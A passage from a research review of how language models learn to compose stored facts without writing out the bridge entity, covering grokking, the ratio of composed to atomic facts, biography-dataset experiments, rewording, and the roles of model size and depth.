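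The failure doesn't show that these models would also fail to compose stored facts. OLMo-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are about as large as Allen-Zhu's largest models, combined newly taught facts with familiar ones. His questions used random names, so the bridge entity was always unfamiliar. That may partly explain the difficulty, as with Balesni and colleagues' invented chains.

A score near chance also doesn't show how much more training a model would need. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that large language models often fall back on guessing when the prompt contains irrelevant statements as well as the two that matter. They then trained a three-layer transformer on such questions. It also guessed for a long time before its accuracy jumped to 100%. If larger models learn in the same way, those at 33% may be close to such a jump or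 nowhere near it. However, the small transformer was trained only on these questions, which make up a small part of ordinary text.

### Small tests that predicted large ones

Allen-Zhu also argues that small synthetic tests can predict which architectures will do better at scale. His main example is the Canon layer, a small addition that mixes each token's internal state directly with those of the three tokens before it. Canon layers helped in synthetic tests on models with fewer than 100 million weights. The benefit was too small to distinguish from random variation in ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. With 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the benefit reappeared, and transformers with Canon layers beat matched ones without them in all eight comparisons. The 8-billion-weight model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens than its match to reach the same score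 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

In the large runs, the simplest linear model also caught up with a more elaborate one once both had Canon layers, as predicted from the small tests.

This is good evidence that small experiments on artificial data can sometimes rank large models correctly, even when medium-sized experiments on real text show no difference. But the successful predictions concern architectures and were mostly checked against general benchmarks. The small experiments also found differences in multi-hop retrieval, which have not been confirmed in large models because nearly all of those models scored too close to chance to rank. So Allen-Zhu's result makes it more plausible that findings about composition in small models carry over to large ones, but it doesn't test any of those findings.

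### Whether composition needs the long run at all

If the right data lets a model learn to combine facts quickly, pretraining may not involve a long delay. This is suggested by the results of He and colleagues, where adding composed examples let the model learn to answer out-of-distribution (OOD) questions within 300,000 steps instead of about a million.

Without those examples, the model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps and began to find the correct bridge entity on out-of-distribution questions during the next 200,000. Over the rest of the long training run, it learned to use that entity for the second hop.

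The longer training gave the model access to more of its old facts, but not a method it could apply freely to new ones. When He and colleagues taught both models new facts, the one trained briefly on more composed examples did as well as the one that had grokked, and both had the trouble with new second hops described earlier.

He and colleagues see a trade-off between data and computation, at least for transformers with shared weights. When composed examples are scarce, developers may have to train until the model groks, but when there are enough examples, they can stop once it has fitted its training data.

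If the same trade-off exists in pretraining, the first prediction needs a qualification, because the delay should be long for facts that the training text rarely combines with others and short or absent for facts that it often combines. An average over all facts could hide this difference. No checkpoint study has yet sorted its questions by how often the training text combines the facts involved.

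### Longer training, better data or larger size

Comparing scores across model generations can't separate the effects of longer training, better data and larger size. To isolate the effect of longer training, a study has to hold data quality and model size constant.

Checkpoints from a single run isolate the effect of training length reasonably well, since the model stays the same size and, in the general phase of Olmo 3, the mixture of text stays the same too. But a later checkpoint in pretraining has also been trained on more text, with more statements of each fact and more sentences that combine facts, so an improvement could come from the extra text or the extra steps. To separate the two, researchers would have to train one model on new text and another on repeated text for the same number of steps.

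Allen-Zhu trained transformers with 1.3 billion weights on 1 trillion and on 2 trillion tokens. Without Canon layers, doubling the training brought no visible gain. The average score on 13 standard benchmarks was 57.7 in both cases, and the score on BabiLong, a set of questions about long texts, some of which need reasoning, fell from 36.0 to 34.1. But the batch sizes and learning rates also differed, BabiLong scores are noisy, and Allen-Zhu treats the comparison as only illustrative. The comparison also doesn't test stored facts.

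The same study gives somewhat clearer evidence that model size helps. With the amount and kind of text held constant, only the 8-billion-weight transformers scored above chance on the two-hop test. However, the result applies only to facts given in the prompt, and a gain from 33% to 50% is modest for a sixfold increase in size.

Changing the data has the largest effects. Allen-Zhu's small transformers had fewer than 100 million weights, yet with Canon layers and plenty of multi-hop examples they quickly became almost perfect at a synthetic retrieval task. His large models had far more weights and far more training, on carefully filtered text, but mostly could not follow a single link. The tasks are not identical, but the contrast is too great for size or training length to explain. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples to pretraining well before the first trillion tokens.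 This is consistent with experiments by He and colleagues, in which adding composed examples replaced about 700,000 training steps.

Longer training may still have a separate benefit. The best evidence is still the 12 cases in which OLMo 7B could recall both facts before it could answer the two-hop question, because the model's size and architecture did not change. A larger test could use Olmo 3 and Apertus, whose training data and checkpoints are public. Because Olmo 3's accuracy varies so much, the test would have to average over many neighbouring checkpoints and follow several hundred questions from when the model first recalls both facts.

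## Fact frequency and the share of combined facts in training data

The second prediction was that, given two equally common facts, pretrained models should more easily compose the one that their training text often combines with other facts than the one it mostly states alone. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on natural facts or published a measurement of φ for a pretraining corpus. Some results from pretrained models agree with the prediction, but the facts that the models composed better may also have been better known or more open to shortcuts.

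In the small experiments, every atomic fact appears equally often, but ordinary text repeats some facts far more often than others and probably states only a few of the combined facts that follow from them.

### How many combinations a set of facts allows

Suppose every entity in a knowledge graph is the subject of d atomic facts. The fact that Barack's wife is Michelle can then be combined with each of the d facts about Michelle to form d two-hop facts. N entities give N × d atomic facts and N × d × d two-hop facts, so φ, the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts, can be at most d.

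The standard small-model world has 20 facts per entity, so its φ can reach 18. With three facts per entity, φ could not exceed 3. If a third of those facts end in a number that has no facts of its own, the limit drops to 2. If the training text contains only one in ten of the remaining combinations, φ is 0.2.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, derive a similar limit for longer chains. In a large random graph with an average of b facts per entity, the ratio of n-hop facts to atomic facts, φ, is at most bⁿ⁻¹. They argue that real knowledge graphs are usually too sparse for grokking, which they think needs a φ of at least about 3.6. They base this estimate on the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

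Real knowledge is not a random graph, though. Suppose the only recorded fact about each of 100 people is that their country is France, and France has 20 facts of its own. These 120 facts involve 121 entities, an average of about one fact per entity, so φ for a random graph would be limited to about 1. But each of the 100 facts about people can be combined with each of the 20 facts about France, giving 2,000 two-hop facts and a φ of nearly 17. Real knowledge could therefore allow many combinations around countries and famous people and very few elsewhere.

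An average φ would not show how unevenly a text uses its facts as second hops. If a text uses 100 of its 1,000 facts as second hops 50 times each and never uses the other 900 that way, φ is 5. That value is within the range that works in small models, but judging by the results from those models, 90% of the facts would be unusable as second hops.

A small increase in a low ratio of composed sentences to atomic facts can raise accuracy a great deal. When Zhang and Chen doubled the ratio from two to four, their standard 8-layer transformer's final accuracy on unseen ID questions rose from 10% to 74% with training on the answer alone, and from 4% to 30% with training on every token. None of their baseline models exceeded 7.2% on entities without any composed sentences. More composed sentences helped only with the facts that the training text combined, as Wang and colleagues had found at higher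 ratios.

### The cost of longer chains

Each added hop multiplies the number of possible combinations. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many more training examples a model needs as hops are added. They built a small world of 250 people and 10 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and a large one of 500 people and 20 relations. They arranged the people in five tiers and used each relation to link a person to a random person in the next tier.

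Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, from scratch. Every training set contained all the single facts, written as sentences, and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested the model on unseen questions with the same number of hops. All the facts in the test questions also appeared in training questions, so this was a test of in-distribution (ID) composition.

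Accuracy on three-hop and four-hop questions stayed below 6% when training used as many of them as had been enough for two hops. The researchers then increased the number of questions in stages, up to 100 times the original, and counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%. The last column of the table is calculated from the size of each world.

| World | Hops | Training questions at which the model succeeded | Accuracy | Share of all possible questions |
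|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 4,000 | 99.8% | 80% |
| Small | 3 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 40% |
| Small | 4 | 80,000 | 96.4% | 16% |
| Large | 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Large | 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The growth is steep, but three points per world are weak evidence for its exact form. The training set sizes tested were also far apart. In the large world, accuracy on four-hop questions was 6.3% with a million training questions and 100% with two million, so the requirement lies between the two. The two-hop requirement could be lower than the table suggests, because the smallest training set was already sufficient.

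To find the cause, they restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to one relation each, and 20,000 questions were then enough. The model still had to retrieve four facts in sequence, so most of the extra questions are needed because of the number of possible combinations of relations, not the length of the chain.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) offers a reason why a model needs so many combinations. To generalize, the model has to learn that different starting points lead to the same bridge entity. It can learn that "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother" are interchangeable if both occur with the same birth year, birthplace and so on. The study proves that, for a simple two-hop task, the training set needed to provide enough of this evidence grows as nᶜ, where n is the number of different tokens and c is between 2 and 2.5.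 Doubling n multiplies the required training set size by between 4 and 5.7. In the study's experiments, the exponent for three hops was higher, at 2.58.

Yao and colleagues repeated their experiment with a GPT-2 model already pretrained on ordinary text. In the large world, it needed as much data as the model without pretraining. In the small world, it needed more, which they attribute to not having tuned the training settings for it. But GPT-2 is an early and very small language model, and the facts were new to it, so the result is little evidence of how current models compose facts they learned in pretraining.

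The steep growth might help explain why Gemini 3 Pro could answer some three-hop questions but hardly any four-hop ones. Ordinary text probably states far fewer four-hop combinations than two-hop ones. But a shortage of layers could cause the same drop in accuracy.

The order of the training data also mattered. Yao and colleagues trained a model first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. In the large world, the model needed 100,000 four-hop questions plus 132,000 easier ones, instead of two million four-hop questions. Mixing the easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start helped much less. Olmo 3's general phase uses randomly ordered text, which is more like the mixed version.

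### Adding composed facts to a real dataset

Abramov and colleagues tried to raise φ for real-world facts, starting from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. They report that its φ is about 0.5. This figure depends on how many questions the dataset's makers chose to include, so it is not an estimate of φ in Wikipedia itself.

The researchers used two OpenAI models to generate more facts and questions, some of them factually wrong. For comparison questions, which ask whether two places are in the same country, they went from 120 atomic and 60 composed facts to 1,000 atomic and 8,000 composed facts, so the ratio of composed to atomic facts (φ) was 8. For composition questions, which have a bridge entity, they went from 200 atomic and 100 composed facts to 800 atomic and 5,000 composed facts, a φ of 6.25. They then trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch for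 up to 300,000 steps.

| Question type | Baseline model, OOD | Model trained on added data, ID | Model trained on added data, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 95–100% on the benchmark, but among OOD questions this figure applies only to comparison questions. Comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half right. They also don't need a bridge entity, and Wang and colleagues' small transformer had already handled OOD facts in comparisons of this kind. On OOD composition questions, the added data made almost no difference.

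The 93% score on ID composition questions is hard to interpret. Abramov and colleagues first define ID questions as new combinations of facts that the model has seen in other combinations. Later they write that these questions reuse combinations from training, and they call the high score a sign of "strong memorization". If the later description is correct, the score isn't evidence of composition.

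In the comparison of low and high φ, the added data increased the number of atomic facts as well as φ, so φ may not be the only cause of any improvement. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three training runs. The gains were smaller when they used full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements of the facts.

Even an unambiguous improvement would not test the second prediction, because the transformer was not pretrained. The experiment mainly shows that the pattern seen in small models can also occur with real names and facts.

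### Three counts that tend to rise together

In ordinary text, the frequency of a fact can mean at least three things. For the fact that Michelle was born in 1964, and the question of when Barack's wife was born, they are:

| Count | What to count | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fact count | Statements that Michelle was born in 1964 | Better recall of the single fact |
| Combination count | Statements that use the fact as a second hop, such as "Sasha's mother was born in 1964" | The practice that standard small models need |
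| Co-occurrence count | Documents that contain both "Barack" and "1964" | A direct link from subject to answer, which is a shortcut |

A page about the Obama family could raise all three counts, so they are easy to confuse. But a profile of Michelle that never mentions her family raises only the fact count, and a speech by Barack about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 raises only the co-occurrence count, though it isn't about Michelle.

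The sentence "Barack's wife was born in 1964" raises both the combination count and the co-occurrence count, so it would invalidate a test that asks when Barack's wife was born. The sentence about Sasha's mother would not, because it trains the model on the second hop without mentioning Barack.

Seeing a fact often in training was not enough for the small models of Ye and colleagues to combine it with other facts. Karmim and colleagues found something similar in models they pretrained themselves, which stayed at chance on two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in training text that combined facts.

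When two facts appear together in training data, a model can score higher on questions that combine them without composing the facts. This may have happened when Balesni and colleagues always put both facts in the same document. In the artificial world of *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a single fact directly linked the subject and the answer for 528 of 6,133 held-out two-hop questions. A model that relied only on such links could answer at most 8.6% of the questions correctly, so these links alone couldn't explain a much higher score.

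### Frequency and composition

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of second-hop frequency in one of their small models at a point when it answered about half of the test questions correctly. They grouped the questions by how many training examples had used the same second fact as a second hop, and accuracy was higher in groups with more such examples. The paper describes these questions inconsistently, as joining two ID facts in the text but as having an OOD first hop in the graph's caption.

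Their result is less confounded than results on natural facts usually are, because each atomic fact had the same weight and the training questions were a random sample. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of combination count. The fact that Michelle was born in 1964 can serve as a second hop only if other facts have Michelle as their answer. Facts with high combination counts therefore tend to have subjects that appear more often as answers, and the model's greater familiarity with those subjects could also help. The result also concerns how quickly the model learned, since it eventually answered nearly all the ID questions.

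It is less clear whether the uneven frequencies of facts in ordinary text make composition harder overall. *The Power of Power Law* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on even and uneven data for tasks such as multi-step arithmetic. Each operation counted as a separate skill, so 2 × 3 + 1 − 4 uses three skills (×3, +1 and −4). Models did better when a few skills were very common in training and most were rare than when all were equally common, even though the test used all skills equally often.

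If the same holds for facts, small experiments that give every fact equal weight could make composition look harder than it is for a model trained on ordinary text. But *The Power of Power Law* tests operations rather than facts, and a model that has learned to multiply by 3 can multiply any number by 3. A fact about Michelle is useful as a second hop only when the first hop leads to Michelle, so learning common facts may help less with rare ones.

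The most relevant result for pretrained models comes from Greenblatt. He selected a subset of his two-hop questions whose facts he thought were more salient, meaning easier to recall. With filler, Opus 4 answered 52% of the subset correctly, compared with 31% of the full set, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the subset (53%) than on the full set (60%).

Better recall alone probably doesn't explain the gain for Opus 4. If Opus 4 combines the facts it recalls equally well in both sets, and recalls each fact independently of the other, its recall rate for single facts in the full set would have to be only 77% of its rate in the salient set, since 0.77² is about 31/52. That would be surprising, because Opus 4.5 recalled nearly all the single facts. However, a model might recall a fact well enough to answer a direct question but not well enough to use it partway through a forward pass.

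Greenblatt also judged which facts were salient rather than counting how often they appear in text. Facts he considers salient probably appear more often, both alone and in combination with other facts, and their entities may appear together more often. The gain could come from any of these differences.

Gemini's lower score is a reason not to treat salience as a general explanation. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling obscure facts about award winners, so it gains less from well-known ones. Changing the questions also changed the solved examples in the prompt, and Gemini's behaviour in this setup was unreliable.

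### Counting facts in training text

Testing the second prediction properly would require counts from a model's training text. *LMEnt* (2025) gives an idea of how uneven those counts would be. It consists of small language models and a Wikipedia pretraining corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, with every entity mention marked. Roughly 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink referring to them in the corpus. Of these, about 74% have ten or fewer such links, and 0.3% have more than a thousand. In the standard small-model world, by contrast, every entity is the subject of exactly 20 facts.

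Researchers have used frequency counts from pretraining data mainly to study single facts. *LMEnt* reports how accuracy on factual questions changes with the amount of training, and gives separate results for questions whose subject and answer often appear together. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) counts entities in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and links their frequency to differences in how models handle logically equivalent facts. Neither result shows whether frequency helps a model combine facts.

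*QuCo-RAG* (2025) counts names in a much larger corpus, the roughly 4 trillion tokens of OLMo-2's pretraining data, using a public index. A local copy would need about 28 terabytes of disk space. The study uses the counts to decide when a model should look up information. It tests multi-hop questions, but because the model can look up information and writes out its reasoning, the scores are weak evidence about latent composition.

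SOCRATES contains only questions with a co-occurrence count of zero, so it can't be used to measure how accuracy changes with co-occurrence. Yang and colleagues also didn't count how often the second fact had served as a second hop, so the dataset can't currently be used to test the second prediction.

A researcher could add that count and compare second-hop facts that have similar fact counts but different combination counts, keeping only questions whose subject and answer never appear together. If a model knows all the single facts but composes the often-combined ones more reliably, that would support the prediction. If the combination count makes no difference, that would be evidence against the prediction, at least for natural facts.

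The rest of the second prediction, that more text with the same mixture should make little difference, is harder to test. With small models, the experimenter can add data while keeping φ fixed, but adding ordinary text of the same kind could raise φ if it counts each distinct fact once, as it does in the small models. For example, a second book about the Obama family will repeat many atomic facts from the first, but may state combinations that the first left out.

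Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a combination. The small models are trained on composed facts that never name the bridge entity, but a newspaper is more likely to print "His wife, Michelle, was born in 1964". That sentence states both facts and names the bridge, so it might teach a model to use Michelle's birth year as a second hop, or only teach it the two facts separately. Searching the data for names can't show which happens, because that depends on how models learn from different wordings.

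## Natural-language wording and rephrasing

In the symbolic experiments, every fact has one form, whereas ordinary text may state the same fact in dozens of ways. Varied wording clearly helps a model answer questions about single facts, but no experiment has yet shown that it is enough to let the model combine them. In the closest natural-language version of the small-model experiments, from June 2026, a model trained on five wordings of each biography answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions.

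### Memorizing a text without learning its facts

The biography experiments began in 2023 with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's part of *Physics of Language Models* on storing and extracting knowledge. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography that gave these facts in that order. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on these texts and fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Then they asked the same questions about the other half.

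The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, since it could continue them correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Even that figure flatters it, because anyone who always answers "New York" gets 13.7% of the work cities right. A model more than five times as large, after 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better. Changing the biographies made a large difference:

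| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal states as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the earlier sentences, for example predicting Meta from a birth date of October 2, 1996 and study at MIT. A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person,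 the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, so the model had attached the facts to the name.

A two-hop question requires the same thing, because once a model has worked out that Barack's wife is Michelle, it has only Michelle to start the second lookup from. If it can find her birth year only after reading the rest of her biography, the second hop will fail. Composing facts learned from running text therefore probably requires some variety in wording and order, although Allen-Zhu and Li tested only single facts here.

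A model can also learn to retrieve facts about people who have only one biography each. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Varied biographies of some people can also make facts about others retrievable. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text did not have this effect, so the celebrity biographies had to resemble the others in form.

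These models were trained on little besides biographies. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested wording in a real language model, OLMo. They resumed its pretraining from saved versions and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, among the usual text. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, and others appeared in ten different wordings. Each time the model was trained on a passage, the probability it gave the right words rose immediately, then gradually fell as training continued on other text.

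The model's probabilities rose most for exact sentences from the passage, less for rewordings, and least for sentences that combined information from several parts of the passage. Training on varied wording almost closed the gap between exact sentences and rewordings. Identical repetition produced larger gains at first, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end the two methods had raised its probabilities by about the same amount. The combined sentences are only loosely comparable to two-hop questions, because their information came from a single passage and they did not require using the result of one lookup in another. *FictionalQA* (2025), which also trains models on invented events, likewise concludes that the conditions for memorizing a text word for word may differ from those for learning its facts.

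### From retrieving a fact to using it

A fact is retrievable if the model can give it in answer to a direct question, and composable if the model can use it as one step of a two-hop question without writing the bridge entity.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a gap of this kind in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, also from 2023. They used the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, which could name the field of study for 98% of people. They gave each of the 100 fields an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked the model for the remainder when the score of a person's field is divided by 5. To answer, the model has to connect the person to the field and the field to the score.

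After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model answered 31.6% of these questions correctly for new people, compared with 20% from guessing. A second model, which learned to write the field first, reached 99.3%. Half of its training examples included the field and half did not, but it scored only 34.2% when it had to answer directly, so practice at writing out the intermediate step barely improved its direct answers.

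The model did succeed on one such task. It reached 95.3% accuracy on whether a person was born in an even-numbered month without writing the month, though this took 50,000 training examples for a rule about 12 months. The luckiness test is harder than an ordinary two-hop question in one respect, because no training sentence gives a field's score without reference to a person. It therefore doesn't quite show that two retrievable facts fail to combine.

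### A natural-language version of the small-model experiment

Karmim and colleagues came closer to that test. They rebuilt the biography dataset with 100,000 people, each with five reworded, shuffled biographies, one friend and one enemy. They could then ask where Marcus Halloway's friend was born without naming the friend, Delia Crane.

The researchers split the people into an exposed group and an unexposed group of 50,000 each. The training text could include statements that combine two facts for the exposed group, but the unexposed group appeared only in biographies. Each person's friends and enemies came from their own group, so no unexposed person appeared in a combined statement, even as the bridge entity. The researchers pretrained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch, fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on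 the unexposed group.

When pretraining included no combined statements, the model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about unexposed people and 1% of two-hop questions, which is chance level. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for exposed people but left it at 1% for unexposed people.

The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the exposed group. Some used sentences and others used triples, a compact database notation that lists an entity, a relation and a value. Implicit statements leave out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), while explicit ones name it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford").

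| Text added about the exposed group | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, unexposed | Single facts, unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Implicit triples | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Explicit triples | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Implicit and explicit triples | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Implicit and explicit sentences | 68% | 1% | 79% |
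| Implicit and explicit, sentences and triples | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All formats | 71% | 1% | 80% |

No format helped with the unexposed group. Single-fact accuracy for that group fell in several runs, probably because biographies then made up only 30% of the training mix. But forgotten facts don't explain the result, because the model answered none of the two-hop questions correctly even when it recalled both single facts. The result was even clearer in a second model of the same size, built like Meta's Llama 3. Trained with implicit triples, it recalled 99% of the single facts about unexposed people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

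This result counts against the idea that a familiar bridge entity is enough for composition. The model was familiar with the unexposed people because it had read five biographies of each many times. Fine-tuning might explain the failure that Balesni and colleagues found when they taught models two invented facts, but it can't explain this result, because the facts were part of pretraining from the start.

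### Why naming the bridge entity did not help

Explicit statements alone left two-hop accuracy at 2%, even for the exposed group, although they seem the more informative kind, since they contain both facts and show how they connect.

The likely reason is that a statement naming the bridge entity lets the model predict the answer from a single fact. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", Delia's name comes just before her birthplace, so the model can predict "Ashford" from her name, using a fact it also learns from her biography. Training covers the steps from Marcus to Delia and from Delia to Ashford, but her name always appears in the text between them, much as it would with chain of thought. An implicit statement omits the name, so the model has to predict "Ashford" from Marcus and the word "friend". Karmim and colleagues give a similar explanation, that implicit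 statements match the test, which also omits the bridge entity.

If this holds for ordinary text, a newspaper sentence such as "His wife, Michelle, was born in 1964" teaches a model two facts but not how to compose them. Researchers estimating φ for a pretraining corpus would then need to count only sentences that omit the bridge entity, and the true ratio may be much lower than an estimate based on searching for related names.

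Karmim's team also suggests that explicit statements become useful alongside implicit ones, but the evidence is mixed. Adding explicit sentences to implicit ones raised GPT-2's accuracy from 54% to 68% but lowered the Llama-style model's from 69% to 58%. Adding explicit triples to implicit ones slightly lowered accuracy in both models.

### What the exposed group's 76% measures

With the best format, the model scored 76% on two-hop questions about exposed people who were not in the fine-tuning data. But training seems to have included the test answers, unlike in the symbolic experiments. The combined statements cover the whole exposed group, and Karmim and colleagues describe withholding only the fine-tuning questions. So the training text probably stated that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford, and the model could have stored "friend's birthplace" as one more fact about Marcus and retrieved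 it like any other.

Two other results support this conclusion. With the best format, the model answered 76% of two-hop questions correctly overall, but only 60% of those whose single facts it knew. A model that worked out its answers from the single facts should do better when it knows both. The model also named people's friends and enemies correctly only about 60% of the time, although every two-hop question starts with one of them. These breakdowns may be unreliable, because the paper's accuracies for individual attributes are too low to fit the 99% it reports for single facts overall. But Karmim and colleagues themselves conclude that the added text creates associations specific to each person instead of "a reusable composition logic".

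The dataset's structure may explain why. Each person has eight facts, and only two of them lead to another person, who also has eight. That allows 16 two-hop facts per person, so φ cannot exceed 2, compared with 7.2 in the usual symbolic setup. Karmim's team calls its mixture deliberately favourable because 70% of the training text was combined statements, but a larger share only repeats the same combinations more often. Under the storage argument, memorizing takes 24 items per person and composing takes up to 16, a much smaller saving than in the symbolic setup.

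Training may also have been too short for this φ. By the paper's token counts, the model trained on implicit sentences made about 400 passes over them, far fewer than Wang and colleagues' symbolic model needed at a much higher φ.

The model may therefore have failed on the unexposed group because it never learned to compose facts, rather than because it learned to do so for some people and could not extend the skill to others. In the celebrity experiment, where the model had clearly learned to retrieve facts, retrieval did extend from one group to another.

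### How far "necessary" goes

Karmim and colleagues suggest that latent composition requires reading combined statements in pretraining. Their design can't fully support this, because an unexposed person's friend is always unexposed too, so both hops of every failed question used facts that had never appeared in combination. A question about an unexposed person with an exposed friend would have tested whether the first-hop success that Ye and colleagues saw with symbols also occurs in natural language.

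Venuto and Venuto provide a direct exception in symbolic data, using a format that shows single facts in the second-hop position. Karmim's unexposed people had the same kind of biographies as everyone else, but these always introduce the person by name at the start, so five wordings may vary the text a good deal without ever putting a fact where a second hop would need it. Feng and colleagues' OLMo-7B is another exception, because it used newly taught facts about familiar cities as second hops.

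The restriction also applies only when the model must answer immediately. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on single facts and on written-out chains that used only some of those facts, then tested it on chains containing the omitted facts. Training on both kinds of data gave better accuracy than training on either alone, so the single facts helped the model complete chains even though they had never appeared in a training chain. The best mixture generally contained more single facts when the chains were longer or covered more of the facts. Their model writes every intermediate entity, which makes the task much easier, but the result is still a reason to try several mixtures, whereas Karmim's team tried only one for each format.

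They acknowledge this limit, and also that they studied only small models and two relations between people and did not test alternative training methods such as reinforcement learning. They leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents could replace explicit training on combinations. Their explicit sentences, which are a very short version of such documents, did not help.

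However, longer texts can refer to a person without giving the name nearby, which could matter. A profile of Barack may mention "his wife" and say a few lines later that "she was born in 1964", with Michelle's name much further back or missing. Such text falls between the explicit and implicit formats, and it may be common. A useful experiment would be to rewrite the combined statements as paragraphs with pronouns and vary the distance between each pronoun and the name, while keeping the test answers out of training.

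### The claim that scale would not matter

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would not change their central result. Earlier work found a compositionality gap in models with up to 175 billion weights, and their own models, with 124, 354 and 774 million weights, all scored 1% on two-hop questions about unexposed people. Their more fundamental argument is that the problem is exposure, and that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal".

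The first reason is weak because a model can have a gap and still answer many questions correctly, as Gemini 3 Pro did on 46% without filler tokens. The second rests on small models that span only a sixfold range of sizes, and the results reported for the two larger sizes come from models that read no combined statements. Those results show that size alone did not produce composition, but not whether a larger model would learn a general method from the exposed group and apply it to the other.

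The argument from exposure is better, but it assumes that the signal has to come from combined statements about the same people, which is what the experiment set out to test. Ordinary training text contains combined statements about many other people and things. An earlier case also gives reason for caution about generalizing from small models. In 2023 Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that scaling would not easily overcome the weaknesses they had found, partly because GPT-4 was right only 52.3% of the time when comparing the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910. Newer models have since added two recalled numbers correctly more than 85% of the time. Adding and comparing are different tasks, and the improvement may not come from size, but a limit seen in small models and one large model of the time did not prove to be general.

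## Model size and depth

The fourth prediction was that larger models would learn to compose facts faster than smaller ones but show the same pattern. Experiments with models trained from scratch support it. The larger models needed fewer training steps than the smaller ones but about as many composed examples. Extra size did not let them use out-of-distribution facts as second hops. The prediction is hard to test on pretrained models because developers rarely disclose the sizes of the models with the best scores.

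Depth, the number of layers, is distinct from the number of weights. Small transformers with very few layers fail at chains of facts that slightly deeper ones can learn. It is less clear that today's pretrained models fail at such chains because they have too few layers.

### Why extra layers might help

Each lookup has to finish before the next can start, and a standard transformer cannot go back to earlier layers, so each lookup has to fit into the layers left after the previous one. If each lookup took ten layers, a 32-layer model could do three in a row but not four, however wide it was.

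The model also has to store the facts in the order it uses them, each in a later layer than the one before. If it stored each fact at one random depth, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, three facts a sixth of the time, and four facts one time in 24. These odds are almost the same for 300 layers as for 30. Extra layers improve them only if the model uses those layers to store facts more than once, as small transformers do with second-hop facts.

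Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. These scores are close to a half and a sixth, probably by coincidence. Its scores rose with filler, which doesn't change the number of layers or where the model stores its facts, so something other than storage order must have caused some of the failures without filler.

### How many layers a hop takes

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of depth in the smaller of their two worlds. They trained models with two to five layers, each on as many questions as their 12-layer model had needed for chains of the same length.

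| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

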